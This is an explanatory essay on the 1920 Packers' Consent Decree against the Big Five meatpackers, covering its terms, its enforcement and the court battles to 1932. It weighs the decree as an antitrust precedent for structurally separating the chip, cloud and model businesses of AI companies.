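# The 1920 Packers' Consent Decree as a precedent for separating AI chip, cloud and model businesses

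## What do vertical integration, structural separation and consent decree mean?

The Packers' Consent Decree was a US court order of 27 February 1920 against the country's five largest meatpackers (Swift, Armour, Morris, Wilson and Cudahy), known as the "Big Five". It required them to sell their stockyards, terminal railroads, market newspapers, retail meat shops and grocery businesses, and to stay out of those trades permanently. It remained in force until the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois vacated it on 23 November 1981 (*Order Terminating Final Judgment as Supplemented and Modified*, 1981).

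*A Strange Sense of Deja Vu* (Aduddell and Cain) ranks the 1920 decree among the most stringent in the history of US antitrust law, which protects competition. The decree mainly targeted a few companies' ownership of successive steps between farm and table. Similarly, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, offer AI models and control applications, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). Could a US court or Congress make such companies choose among those businesses, as the packers had to, and would the public gain if it did? Nobody seems to have argued the comparison at length in print, so the parallels are inferences and need testing one at a time.

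### Two supply chains

In 1920 a farmer shipped cattle, hogs or sheep by rail to a stockyard, a public market where packers came to buy. The packing plant slaughtered the animals and dressed the carcasses. Refrigerated railroad cars carried the meat to a branch house, the packer's cold-storage depot in a town or city. The branch house supplied hotels, restaurants and butchers, and the butchers sold the meat to households.

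When someone types a question into ChatGPT, they are using an application. The application uses a model, the trained system that produces the answer. The model runs in a cloud, which consists of data centres whose owner, the cloud provider, rents out computing power. The data centres depend on AI chips, processors for training and running models, which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, call these steps the layers of a "technology stack". Most of the argument about AI companies concerns frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time.

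| Position | Meat, 1920 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stockyard: farmers sell livestock to packers | Chip: a designer sells AI processors |
| 2 | Packing plant: the packer turns livestock into meat | Cloud: a provider rents out data centres full of chips |
| 3 | Branch house: the packer sells chilled meat to shops and hotels | Model: a developer trains a model and sells access to it |
| 4 | Shop: the butcher sells to households | Application: a chatbot or coding tool reaches the user |

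The table matches the two chains only by position, and later sections test how well the comparison holds. Unlike the meat, which passed through all four stages, a chip stays in the data centre, where the cloud provider sells time on it repeatedly, often to customers who build no models.

### Owning several steps

Vertical integration means that one owner holds two or more successive stages of a supply chain. A packer that owned the stockyard where it bought cattle, the plant that slaughtered them and the branch house that sold the beef was vertically integrated. So is Google, which designs its own AI chips (TPUs), runs a cloud and builds the Gemini models. A company can integrate backward, towards its suppliers, or forward, towards its customers. In *United States v. Swift & Company* (1960), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained that the decree kept the packers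 from extending their power backward into livestock marketing or forward into retailing, and left their packing business whole.

Ownership can also be partial, as it often is in AI. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and none owns it outright. Whether such a stake amounts to integration depends on the influence that comes with it. The 1920 decree avoided this question by forbidding the packing companies to own any shares in the grocery businesses it closed to them.

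Integration can help buyers. When separate companies own two stages, each adds its own profit margin, and a single owner that takes one margin may find that it pays to charge less. One owner can also design the stages to fit each other, for instance a chip around the models that will run on it. Competition officials who met in December 2025 credited integration with steadier supply and higher returns on research as well, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026). (The OECD is a policy organisation of mostly rich countries.)

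It can also hurt them through foreclosure, in which the owner uses its control of one stage to deny rivals something they need at another stage, or to charge them more for it. Buyers then have fewer companies to choose from and may pay more. The officials also worried about milder forms, such as giving rivals late access to new technology.

Under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2020, an integrated company's refusal to sell an input meets the test only if its rivals cannot find another supplier and competition in their market falls as a result, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law-firm articles. The summary gives the example of a headphone maker that buys the only manufacturer of Bluetooth chips. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, withdrew those guidelines in 2021, but their replacement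 includes a similar concern. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 5*, officials look at whether a merged company could limit access to something its rivals use to compete. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported that the FTC was applying the current guidelines to AI mergers.

In the meatpacking case, the government's example was the terminal railroads, the short lines that joined the long-distance railroads to the stockyards and packing plants. It alleged that control of these lines gave the Big Five the power to discriminate against other packers. The packers denied it, and no court ever ruled on it.

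Ramzanali and Rajan give the AI example of Windsurf, a startup whose leading coding tool used an Anthropic model by default. When reports spread that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access, and Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help OpenAI. Anthropic also sold a rival coding tool, Claude Code. The episode shows that a supplier that competes with its customers has a motive to cut them off and can do so very quickly. It probably falls short of foreclosure in the strict sense, since OpenAI, Google and others sold competing models.

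### Taking the steps apart

Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids one owner to hold certain businesses together, which removes the motive that common ownership creates. The decree forbade the packers to hold any interest in a stockyard, and an AI version might forbid a cloud provider to own a developer of frontier models. This kind of separation divides a company between stages of production and need not make it smaller at the stage it keeps. The decree did not, for example, split Swift into several competing packers.

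When a company already owns both businesses, separation has to begin with divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of one of them. The packers had 90 days to give the court a plan for disposing of their stockyards. A court order for Google to sell its TPU design business would be a divestiture too. A divestiture order also needs a continuing ban, because the seller could otherwise buy the business back or build a new one.

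A line-of-business ban keeps a company out of a named trade, whether or not that trade is part of its supply chain. The decree barred the packers from dealing in 145 named items, among them coffee, cigars, china and furniture, none of which a packer needs to sell beef. The government's theory, roughly, was that the packers would use their distribution network to take over the rest of the grocery trade. The equivalent for AI would be an order that kept a model developer out of, say, online retail or banking. Separation and line-of-business bans are easy to confuse because the 1920 decree contained both, but the arguments for them differ. Foreclosure is a reason to take stockyards away from a packer, but not to stop it selling china.

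An access rule lets the owner keep the business but requires it to serve rivals on fair and equal terms. Congress imposed such a rule on stockyards in the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, which required their owners to provide reasonable services without discrimination. McEowen (2020) describes the packers' consent to the decree as an attempt to ward off the Act while Congress was still debating it. For AI, Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule, under which a model developer could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality among similar customers, including its own products. Such a rule leaves the motive to discriminate in place, so somebody has to watch for violations. Narechania and Sitaraman include both structural separation and non-discrimination rules among their tools for the AI layers.

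### What a court can order

The government sued the packers under the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust law. The Act outlaws combinations, meaning agreements between separate companies that restrain trade, and monopolisation, which a single company can commit by gaining or keeping control of a market through improper means. In its 1920 complaint, the government accused the packers of both. It alleged that they had agreed what share of the livestock each would buy, and that they had monopolised the meat trade while trying to expand into other foods.

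Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban on restraining trade to unreasonable restraints, as the FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are so harmful that courts accept no excuse for them. Vertical integration, which means owning successive stages of a supply chain, is by contrast lawful in itself, and the government has to prove that the owner also restrained trade or monopolised a market.

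Deliberate price-fixing can bring criminal charges and up to ten years in prison, but most government cases are civil and are meant to repair the market. Section 4 of the Sherman Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Jurisdiction of courts; duty of United States attorneys; procedure* (2023), empowers federal courts to "prevent and restrain" violations. Under this power, a judge can forbid a practice, order a company to deal with its rivals or make it sell a business. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1928 that the suit against the packers was based on this section.

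In its note for the OECD's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016), the US government says a civil remedy should stop the illegal practice, prevent its return and restore the competition that would have existed without it. The remedy also needs a close logical link to the harm. It may forbid conduct that is lawful in itself but comes dangerously close to a repeat violation, which the government calls "fencing in". By that standard, the ban on the packers selling china and furniture looks very broad.

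A consent decree is a court order whose terms the government and the defendant negotiate and then ask a judge to enter. It can contain the same commands as a judgment after trial, where the government has to prove its case, the court decides whether the defendant broke the law, and the loser can appeal. A defendant that agrees to a decree need not admit breaking the law, and it cannot appeal because it agreed to the order. The decree binds like any other court order, and a company that disobeys it risks fines for contempt of court.

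On a single day in 1920, the government filed its complaint, the packers filed answers denying every material allegation, and the court entered a decree that the parties had already written. The court heard no evidence and made no findings, as the District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted forty years later. This limits the decree's value as a precedent. It shows that large companies can agree under pressure to give up their integration, but not that the integration was illegal or that a judge would have ordered the same sales after a trial.

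Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, has faced both procedures. The Justice Department settled its suit, and the settlement was still before a judge in September 2026, when the American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, filed a comment on it. New York went to trial, and in April 2026 a jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolised the market for large amphitheatres and had overcharged ticket buyers by $1.72 a ticket.

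Settlement is the usual outcome. In 1974, about 80% of the judgments that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division obtained were consent decrees, according to a law review article cited by the American Antitrust Institute. Settling spares both sides the cost of a trial and the risk of losing. Each side also gives something up, which affects how judges interpret the decree.

In *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), a case about the packers' own decree, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a consent decree's meaning must be found "within its four corners", not in what one side hoped to achieve by it. The bus company Greyhound had bought a majority of Armour. The government objected because Greyhound also owned restaurants and a catering firm, which it argued were food businesses of the kind the decree closed to Armour. The justices let the purchase stand by four votes to three, because the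 decree barred Armour from owning a food retailer but did not bar a food retailer from owning Armour. The decree was therefore never the complete structural separation that the government believed it had won. An AI order would leave the same gap if it barred cloud providers from buying model developers but did not bar model developers from buying cloud providers.

Congress changed the procedure for consent decrees in 1974 with the Tunney Act, after a scandal over an antitrust settlement with the conglomerate ITT, which had pledged $400,000 to support President Nixon's re-election. The Justice Department now has to publish a proposed decree, explain it in plain language and take public comments for at least 60 days. A judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest, though the government keeps broad discretion over what to accept. The department's standard decree expires after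 ten years, while the packers' decree had no end date.

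## What were the meatpackers accused of, and what did they agree to give up?

The government accused the Big Five of using their stockyards, railroad cars and cold-storage depots to drive out smaller packers and move into groceries. Under the decree, they gave up the stockyards, the retail meat shops and most of their grocery business, but kept meatpacking, the one trade the government said they had already monopolised.

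### From the beef pools to Palmer's bargain

By 1920 the dispute was almost twenty years old. Before 1902 the large packers ran beef pools. Swift & Company admitted in its *Analysis and Criticism of Part II of the Report* (1919) that a central bureau had decided each week how much fresh beef to send to each eastern market, but defended this as a way to prevent gluts of a perishable food. The government sued in 1902, and in 1905 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an injunction barring combinations among the packers. According to Swift, the injunction still let them hold meat back from an overstocked market in good faith, but the company had dropped the pools anyway because the public disliked them.

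Swift, Armour and Morris also planned a merger in 1902 but could not finance it. They put the small packers they had already bought into a jointly owned firm, the National Packing Company, whose directors discussed the state of the trade at their meetings. Prosecutors later charged the packers with an illegal combination. Part of their evidence was that each company's share of livestock purchases hardly changed from year to year, which suggested they had agreed on the shares. The packers won an acquittal in 1912 and broke up National Packing the same year, dividing its plants among the three owners.

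In 1917 President Wilson assigned a new inquiry to the Federal Trade Commission, then only a few years old. The Commission's agents went through the packers' files, and its lawyers examined witnesses at public hearings. At the Boston hearing in December 1917, one of those lawyers, Francis Heney, said that nobody had a right to bring a lawyer or call witnesses because this was an investigation and not a trial. Swift complained that the packers could not cross-examine anyone, and that the Commission published letters that hurt the company and left out letters that helped it. The complaint about procedure seems fair, because the packers never had the chance to test the Commission's extensive evidence as they would have in court.

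The Federal Trade Commission released a summary of its findings in the summer of 1918, then published them in six parts (1919), on subjects that included collusion and the packers' methods, grocery business and profits. The National Farmers' Union, in *Special Commission Appointed to Investigate Packers Makes Report* (1918), told farmers that five companies controlled half the meat supply of the Allied nations and had used their power to manipulate the livestock market. The Commission wanted the federal government to acquire and run the stockyards, livestock cars, refrigerator cars, and as many branch houses and cold stores as competition required. This went much further than anything the packers later signed.

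Congress was still taking testimony on proposed legislation when the packers signed the decree. *Public Policy Toward "The Greatest Trust in the World"* (Aduddell and Cain, 1981) lists hearings on three sets of bills, named after Sims, Kenyon and Gronna, that ran from December 1918 to April 1920. *Government Control of Meat-Packing Industry* (1919) is the record of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's hearings in January and February 1919.

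A. Mitchell Palmer, who became Attorney General in March 1919, took up the case himself. His staff spent eight months on it, presented part of it to a grand jury in Chicago and prepared to take the results to another in New York. Before the New York jury began its hearings, the packers told Palmer they would settle. A cable from Washington dated 18 December, *The Meat Trust*, reported that they had agreed to sell their stockyards, stockyard railroads, market newspapers and public cold stores, and to leave retail meat and wholesale groceries for good. Palmer explained the next day that he had dropped the antitrust prosecution because the packers consented to a decree, according to the newspaper report *Dissolving the Meat Trust*.

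Palmer argued that the packers' concessions gave the public more than a long court battle could have. The packers avoided a criminal trial and could hope that Congress would lose interest in government ownership.

### The government's account of the packers' power

On 27 February 1920 the government sued 135 defendants: the Big Five, 80 of their subsidiaries and 50 officers, directors and shareholders. Judge Hoffman summarised the complaint in *United States v. Swift & Company* (1960), when he had to decide whether to relax the decree. According to the complaint, the Big Five and their owners' families controlled 574 firms, and their combined sales came to $3.2 billion in 1918.

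The government's account began with the stockyards. Farmers who had shipped cattle to a yard could not easily take them home, because that meant paying for more feed and freight. By the government's count, the Big Five had controlling interests in 22 of the country's 50 market stockyards. A yard's owner set the charges for penning, feeding and weighing animals, so the Big Five earned money on every animal a rival bought in their yards. The owner also decided which commission men (the agents who sold livestock for farmers) got offices and well-placed pens, which banks could open there to lend to cattle raisers, and who could buy the animals that died. Above all, the owner usually controlled the land next to the yard, where a packing plant had to be to get animals cheaply, so a new packer might have to ask its largest competitors for a site.

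The government said the terminal railroads gave the Big Five another way to hinder rivals, because a railroad's owner could delay loading a competitor's animals or moving its cars to the main line. Farmers lived far from the yards and relied on market newspapers for prices, so a packer that controlled the news could draw more animals to market when it wanted to buy, and the larger supply would lower the price. Aduddell and Cain note that the Commission identified six papers the packers wholly or partly controlled.

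The most serious charge was that the packers had agreed on each one's share of the livestock. Such an agreement would have removed their reason to bid against each other, since a packer could not have gotten more cattle by offering farmers more money. The Commission said, in a passage that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1922 decision in *Stafford v. Wallace*, that the packers were almost the only buyers in some markets and so held "a whip hand" over the commission men.

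The Big Five sold their meat through a distribution network that rivals could not match. They had 77 branch houses in 1890, 591 in 1900 and 1,120 in 1917, according to Aduddell and Cain. The complaint put the total for competing packers that sold across state lines at 139. The Big Five also ran 90% of the industry's route cars, refrigerated railroad cars that followed a fixed line and delivered small orders to towns without a branch house. Motor trucks served buyers the railroad could not conveniently reach.

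The government argued that the packers sold foods such as canned salmon to help them control the price of meat. When meat became expensive, families bought fish, beans, cheese or eggs instead, which limited what the packers could charge. To raise meat prices and keep them up, the packers would have to control these substitutes too. In the grocery section of its report, the Federal Trade Commission (1920) added two simpler motives. The packers' salesmen already called on grocers and soda fountains, and could take orders for other goods on the same visit. The packers also bought large amounts of salt and spices for their own plants, and could buy more to resell.

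The network made this expansion cheap because a truck already taking bacon to a grocer could carry canned peaches too at almost no extra cost. The government alleged that the packers combined this advantage with temporary prices so low that competing grocers gave up. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932) that the complaint gave only these two reasons for keeping the packers out of the grocery business.

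### What the decree ordered

The decree, *United States vs. Swift and Company* (1920), was issued by the Supreme Court of the District of Columbia, which was a trial court despite its name. It has eighteen numbered paragraphs, most of which address a particular accusation.

| Accusation | Remedy | Paragraphs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed shares of livestock purchases | Ban on combinations and monopoly | 1 | In force at once |
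| Control of stockyards, terminal railroads and market newspapers | Sale, and a permanent ban on owning them | 2, 10, 13 | Sale plan in 90 days; court then sets the date |
| Ownership of retail meat shops | Sale, except shops for employees at the plants | 6, 11 | Nine months, then the Attorney General may ask for a date |
| Control of public cold-storage warehouses | Sale, except those at stockyards where the packers had plants | 7, 11 | Same as for the shops |
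| Expansion into other foods and goods | Exit from 14 classes of goods | 4, 5, 12 | Two years |
| Expansion into milk | Exit from fresh milk and cream | 8 | None stated |
| Use of the meat network to undercut grocers | Ban on carrying the 14 classes of goods | 3 | None stated |
| Expansion into poultry, butter, eggs and cheese | None, though the government could sue later | 15 | None |

The decree's weakest remedy was for the most serious accusation, that the packers had colluded. Paragraph 1 told them not to combine or monopolise, which the Sherman Act already forbade to everyone and the 1905 injunction already forbade to some of them. Paragraph 9 forbade illegal trade practices. Justice Brandeis, who wrote the Supreme Court's 1928 opinion on the decree, accepted that these two paragraphs might have been too general to survive an appeal on their own. The decree's new restrictions were on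 which businesses the packers could own. It is therefore a precedent for dividing companies along a supply chain, but a poor one for stopping rivals from colluding, and an AI order modelled on it would have the same weakness.

The decree's orders on ownership covered the livestock markets that supplied the packing plants, the butcher's shops that sold their meat, and goods that had little to do with meat.

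The decree's strictest restraint was on backward integration. Paragraph 2 barred both the companies and the individual defendants from holding any interest in a public stockyard, a stockyard railroad or a market newspaper. The court could give the packers more time to sell if they had tried and failed to do so on reasonable terms. It could also let the individual defendants, who included the packing companies' owners, keep shares in a yard as long as they did not control it.

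A stockyard is worth little if the packing plants beside it close, and the government said that packers had once obtained free shares in yards by threatening to move their plants. Paragraph 13 of the decree therefore required the buyer of a yard and the packer to sign a ten-year agreement. The buyer would keep the yard open and run it efficiently, and the packer would keep operating its plant there, unless a livestock shortage or something else outside their control prevented it. A similar clause in an AI order might oblige a company that sold its cloud business to keep buying computing power from the new owner for some years.

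The decree barred the packers from running butcher's shops, except for their own workers, but they could still sell meat wholesale to any butcher or hotel. They had to start selling their other shops and public cold stores at once. If any remained unsold after nine months, the Attorney General could ask the court to set a final date for the sale. The packers could still own whatever cold storage they needed for their own goods, and could rent out spare space to the public.

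Most of the decree's text restricted the packers' business in other products. Paragraph 4 barred them from making, selling or transporting goods in 14 classes, and from owning any share in a firm that did. The classes were fish, vegetables, fruit, sweets and soft drinks, preserves, condiments, coffee and tea, nuts, flour and sugar, bread, cereals, grain, grape juice and a miscellaneous group. The named items include Coca-Cola, structural steel and brass castings for heavy guns. The Supreme Court counted 144 items, 114 of them foods, while Hoffman counted 145. The list was probably an inventory of what the packers actually sold, since fruit-pitting machinery, for example, also appears in the Commission's catalogue of their sidelines.

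The decree still let a packer buy any of these goods as supplies for its own plants and staff canteens, and sell them in combination with meat. A packer could sell pork and beans, for instance, but not plain canned beans. The packers had two years to sell off their stock and their grocery subsidiaries, and in that time the Attorney General could ask the court to make them report their progress.

The rules were looser for the 50 individuals. Paragraph 5 only barred them from holding half or more of the votes in a firm, and only in the first ten of the 14 classes. Those ten did not include cereals or grain. As the text reads, a member of the Armour family could have personally owned a grain company of any size, as long as it did not use the packing company's trucks and branch houses. This mattered because the Armour Grain Company's sales in 1917 equalled 22.6% of all the grain Chicago received,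 according to the Federal Trade Commission.

Paragraph 3 went beyond ownership and barred the packers from letting anyone use their branch houses, route cars or trucks for the banned goods. An independent wholesaler could not pay Armour to carry its canned peaches to a small town, even if the truck was half empty. This closed an obvious way around the decree, because the government had accused the packers of contracting for the whole output of nominally independent food companies and selling it through their own network. It also wasted capacity that independent grocers might have used. An access rule would instead have opened the network to them on equal terms. An AI order modeled on paragraph 3 would stop a cloud provider from hosting any frontier model, including those of independent developers.

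The packers could use their refrigerator cars for other goods only by leasing them in good faith to railroads that served the public. They could sell surplus trucks and depots free of restrictions. But to sell any substantial part of the network, they had to notify the Attorney General and get the court's approval.

Paragraph 14 exempted the packers' export business from the decree, so they could do anything in foreign trade that other laws allowed. The exemption did not cover the 14 classes of goods, so the packers could not, for example, make or sell canned fruit in the United States even if all of it went abroad.

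Enforcement relied on the Attorney General. Paragraph 16 let him inspect a packer's books only after he had written to the company and described a particular suspected violation in reasonably specific terms. The company then had to hand over everything relevant. The decree appointed no outside monitor and required no regular reports. These limits were a serious weakness because the decree depended on knowing who owned small blocks of shares in hundreds of companies.

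Paragraph 17 also required the packers to submit for review any sale of the affected businesses since 1 October 1919. Because that date fell before Palmer announced the settlement, a packer could not escape the terms by selling its stockyards to friends before the announcement. Under paragraph 18 the court kept the power to add to the decree and to hear requests about it, and both sides used this provision in the long court fights that followed.

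### What the packers kept

The packers kept all their slaughterhouses and processing plants. They also kept their branch houses, refrigerator cars and trucks, which the Commission had wanted the government to take over to the extent necessary for competition. They could keep growing within meatpacking as long as they did not monopolise the trade. Hoffman concluded that the decree "hemmed in" their economic power without destroying it.

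They also kept poultry, butter, eggs and cheese, although the complaint had accused them of trying to control all four. Palmer said that, given the packers' share of those trades and how free the markets were, it would not yet be fair to exclude the packers from them. That is hard to reconcile with the Federal Trade Commission's estimates for 1918, when four of the five packers handled 49.5% of the dressed poultry shipped in the United States and 33% of the eggs, and their reported cheese sales equalled 49% of the country's factory output. The five also made about half the country's margarine, which the decree did not restrict either.

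Among the banned goods, Swift's subsidiary Libby, McNeill & Libby sold a third of the canned asparagus and 27% of the canned pineapple. It had less than a tenth of the world's canned salmon, and Armour's share of the rice trade was even smaller. The decree thus let the packers keep selling several of the foods in which their share was largest. This was probably because poultry, butter, eggs and cheese need refrigeration, as meat does, and suited the packers' rail cars and depots better than coffee or cigars did.

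The loss in sales was modest too. Armour advertised in 1919 that groceries made up only 4.6% of its business. The Commission objected that this figure left out many foods that grocers sold or had once sold: poultry, butter, eggs, cheese, margarine, lard substitutes, peanut butter, salad and cooking oils, and canned chicken and turkey. The decree did not name any of these foods, so Armour's figure is a fair guide to what it gave up, about $40 million of its $861 million in 1918 sales. That sum does not include the grain business, and the packers also lost the income from the stockyards.

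### How strong was the government's case?

No court weighed the evidence. The judge entered the decree on the day the government sued, and by then its terms had been public for more than two months. The packers said they consented only to avoid "a position of antagonism to the Government". The decree states that it is not a ruling that the packers broke any law.

The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless treated the accusations as facts when it refused to relax the decree in 1932. Justice Cardozo wrote that the packers had abused their power grossly and persistently. Justice Butler objected in dissent that the government had agreed to the clause denying any proof of guilt, just as the packers had agreed to the rest. Butler was right on this point, because a defendant's consent shows that it preferred the decree to a trial, and a company facing a grand jury and hostile bills in Congress might prefer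 that even if it were innocent.

Aduddell and Cain, both economists, concluded that the government had "a very weak case". They read the settlement as a trade in which the government accepted the packers' dominance in meat and the packers gave up other foods. They also tested one of the Commission's most striking claims, that Armour had become the world's largest rice merchant in 1917 although it had hardly sold rice before. Armour's 30 million pounds came to less than 2% of the 1.56 billion pounds that American farmers grew that year. The 30 million pounds was roughly what Armour had acquired in eleven months, but the Commission's figures for sales by Armour's branch houses add up to only about 16 million pounds, or 1% of the crop.

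Aduddell and Cain also pointed out that the Commission had studied the industry in wartime, when unusual conditions raised the big packers' share of the meat trade. They found no good evidence for the Commission's claim that the packers had harmed farmers and food retailers. They doubted the wider theory that owning successive stages of an industry shuts out rivals, and cited the economist George Stigler, who thought American antitrust law had long been too suspicious of mergers between suppliers and customers.

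The rice test does not refute the Commission's argument. The Commission told the story mainly to show how quickly a packer could enter any food trade it chose. Between mid-September 1917 and early February 1918, Armour bought 20.7 million pounds of rice, almost all from one milling company, and sold 5.8 million. It held the rest while prices rose and the authorities urged families to eat rice instead of wheat and meat. Wholesale grocers in several states told the Commission that they could find rice only in the packers' hands, and a Philadelphia broker said that Swift would not sell them any. Armour replied that it was filling gaps in rice distribution. A stock of 15 million pounds, about 1% of the crop, could hardly have moved the national price, but it might well have caused shortages for wholesalers who depended on the same mills.

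The Commission had better evidence that the packers used meat to force other goods on shopkeepers. A Texas firm wrote that a grocer had ordered bacon and lard from a packer, and the salesman had added five cases of corn flakes. The grocer refused them, but the packing house told him he could not return part of a shipment, and he kept them because customers were waiting for the bacon. A Michigan salesman reported that a packer had threatened to open a cut-price shop next door to a grocer who would not stock its cereal. If stories like these were typical, the packers were using their strength in meat to win customers in a separate trade, and a ban on dealing in cereal would stop it. However, they came secondhand from the packers' competitors.

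The evidence for the central charge, that the packers had agreed on shares of livestock, was much the same kind that had failed in 1912. Steady percentages would be expected if the packers had a secret agreement, but also if five large buyers watched each other closely and none let another get ahead. The 1912 acquittal did not prove innocence, since prosecutors in a criminal case have to remove all reasonable doubt, and the Commission had since collected internal letters and telegrams. But Swift said the Commission had printed only parts of some telegrams, and a trial would have been the place to find out who was right.

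The government did not need to prove any of this to justify making the packers sell the stockyards, because a government may reasonably want to remove the motive for foreclosure before anyone can prove harm. The case for the grocery ban was weaker because it rested on a forecast. The Federal Trade Commission conceded that neither the packers nor their competitors kept the cost records needed to show who was more efficient. It then argued that either the packers had lower costs and would raise prices once their rivals had gone, or they had no advantage except money and unfair methods and would drive out rivals anyway. The Commission did not discuss the possibility that the packers had lower costs and would keep their prices low, in which case the ban would have made groceries more expensive.

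## Why did the decree take thirteen years to carry out and sixty-one to end?

The packers had agreed to leave the grocery trade by February 1922 but did not do so until June 1933, after a fruit cannery and then the packers had fought the decree in court. By then the U.S. Supreme Court had set a test that made the decree very hard to change, and the packers stayed out of groceries until they reached a new agreement with the government in 1971.

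| Period | State of the decree |
|---|---|
| February 1920 to April 1925 | In force, but the packers missed the deadline for leaving groceries |
| May 1925 to July 1929 | Suspended as a whole |
| July 1929 to June 1933 | In force again, with extra time to comply; in 1932 the Supreme Court reversed a 1931 order relaxing the grocery ban |
| June 1933 to December 1971 | Fully in force |
| December 1971 to November 1981 | Changed three times, then ended |

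### The canneries' challenge

The decree settled a dispute between the government and the packers, but it also affected companies that had not signed it. Wholesale grocers gained because five large competitors had promised to leave their trade. In the autumn of 1921 two grocers' associations got permission to join the case, but only to be told of any proposed change that might take away the decree's protection and to have the court hear their objections.

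California Cooperative Canneries had a ten-year contract to supply all the California canned fruit that Armour needed, and had committed most of its output to it. Armour could not buy the fruit without breaking the decree, so in April 1922 the cooperative asked the court to cancel the whole decree. It argued, among other things, that a court could not issue such an order against companies that admitted no wrongdoing, and that the government's complaint did not allege that the grocery business was illegal. Aduddell and Cain (1981), in *The Consent Decree in the Meatpacking Industry, 1920–1956*, note that the canners had close ties to Armour. Unlike Armour, the canners had not consented to the decree and were free to attack it.

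The trial judge refused to let the cooperative into the case, but in June 1924 the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia overruled him and told him to hear the cooperative's arguments. That November Swift and Armour also asked the trial court to declare the decree void, although they had agreed to it. They said there had been no real dispute for a court to decide, that nobody had proved any facts, and that the Attorney General had no power to make such a bargain.

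On 1 May 1925 the trial court rejected the packers' motions. But because of the appeals court's ruling, it suspended the decree until it could hear the canneries in full. The suspension also halted the orders on stockyards and butcher's shops, though the canneries' dispute was over canned fruit.

The packers' appeal took nearly three years, much of it spent arguing over which court should hear it. Under the Expediting Act of 1903, appeals in the government's antitrust suits went straight to the Supreme Court, but Swift and Armour had gone to the Court of Appeals. That court dismissed their case in January 1927, reinstated it the same month and then sent it to the Supreme Court, which upheld the decree in March 1928. Justice Brandeis held that an injunction restrains future conduct, so the trial court had not needed proof of past violations, and that even a gross mistake in the decree would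 not have made it void.

The suspension remained in force after this ruling. The government asked the Court of Appeals to withdraw its 1924 order, and the court refused without giving a reason. The case went back to the Supreme Court, which ended the matter on 20 May 1929 in *United States v. California Co-Operative Canneries*. Brandeis held that the Court of Appeals had never had the power to hear the canneries' appeal, again because of the Expediting Act. He added that, as far as the record showed, the government had not asked the trial court to lift the suspension after winning in 1928.

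The four-year suspension therefore resulted from a court's mistake about its powers under a law that Congress had passed to speed up antitrust cases. The packers took advantage of the delay but did not cause all of it. Outsiders could delay an AI order too. A model developer with a ten-year contract for a defendant's computing power, for instance, would have as good a reason to challenge a settlement as the canneries had.

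### Cardozo's test

The trial court lifted the suspension on 24 July 1929. Swift and Armour asked for more time the same day and got it. In August they changed their argument, accepting that the decree had been valid in 1920 but saying that changes in the food trade had since made it useless and unfair.

The packers said the number of chain shops had grown from 27,000 to 75,000 and that one chain, A&P, sold about as much as the largest packer. More shops sold meat and groceries together. Trucks and paved roads let small packers reach towns that only the Big Five's refrigerated railroad cars had served. The court had placed Swift's and Armour's stockyard shares with two trustees. The packers said these trustees had held hearings at the yards and found nothing unfair in how the yards operated.

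Judge Jennings Bailey gave the packers part of what they wanted in January 1931. He kept them out of stockyards because stockyard owners had many chances to grant secret favours, and out of retailing because he thought they would almost wipe out independent grocers. But he let them make groceries and sell them wholesale, using spare room in their branch houses and railroad cars. He reasoned that the old combination had broken up and that stopping a company from using its own facilities economically was an extreme measure.

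The government and the wholesale grocers appealed, and the packers did not contest the parts they had lost. On 2 May 1932 the Supreme Court restored the original decree by four votes to two. Three justices took no part, including Chief Justice Hughes, who had represented Swift in the 1928 appeal.

Justice Cardozo, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932), first agreed with the packers that a court could modify the decree. The grocers had argued that a consent decree was a contract, which a judge could not rewrite. Cardozo answered that it was a court order like any other, and that a court could always adapt an order governing future conduct.

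Cardozo then limited the question to whether later changes had removed the dangers behind the grocery ban, leaving aside whether the ban had been wise in 1920. He found that both dangers in the government's complaint, cheap distribution and ruinous price-cutting, remained. The packers themselves argued that they should be let back into the grocery trade because they could still distribute groceries cheaply. The four remaining packers were also still very large, selling more than $2.5 billion of goods in 1929, against $407 million for their thirteen main competitors.

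The chain stores did not reassure Cardozo either. They made few of the foods they sold and bought their meat from the packers, so packers who could also offer groceries would start with an advantage over every other wholesaler. He also thought Bailey had been inconsistent to let the packers into wholesale groceries because the meat monopoly had ended, but keep them out of retailing, where the same reasoning applied.

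The packers' remaining argument was that the decree hurt them. Cardozo agreed that they would be better off without it, but said that the Court would change it only on a "clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions", and only if the original dangers had become "attenuated to a shadow". Lower courts applied this language to many kinds of consent decrees for the next sixty years.

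Justice Butler, joined by Justice Van Devanter, thought that the packers had met any sensible test. The government had formally agreed that they now competed with one another, and their profits were low. Butler argued that filling the packers' half-empty trucks with groceries would cut costs and so lower prices, which was the purpose of the Sherman Act. He added that the law did not entitle wholesale grocers to protection from competition, and that the government could ask for the ban again if the packers went back to unfair methods.

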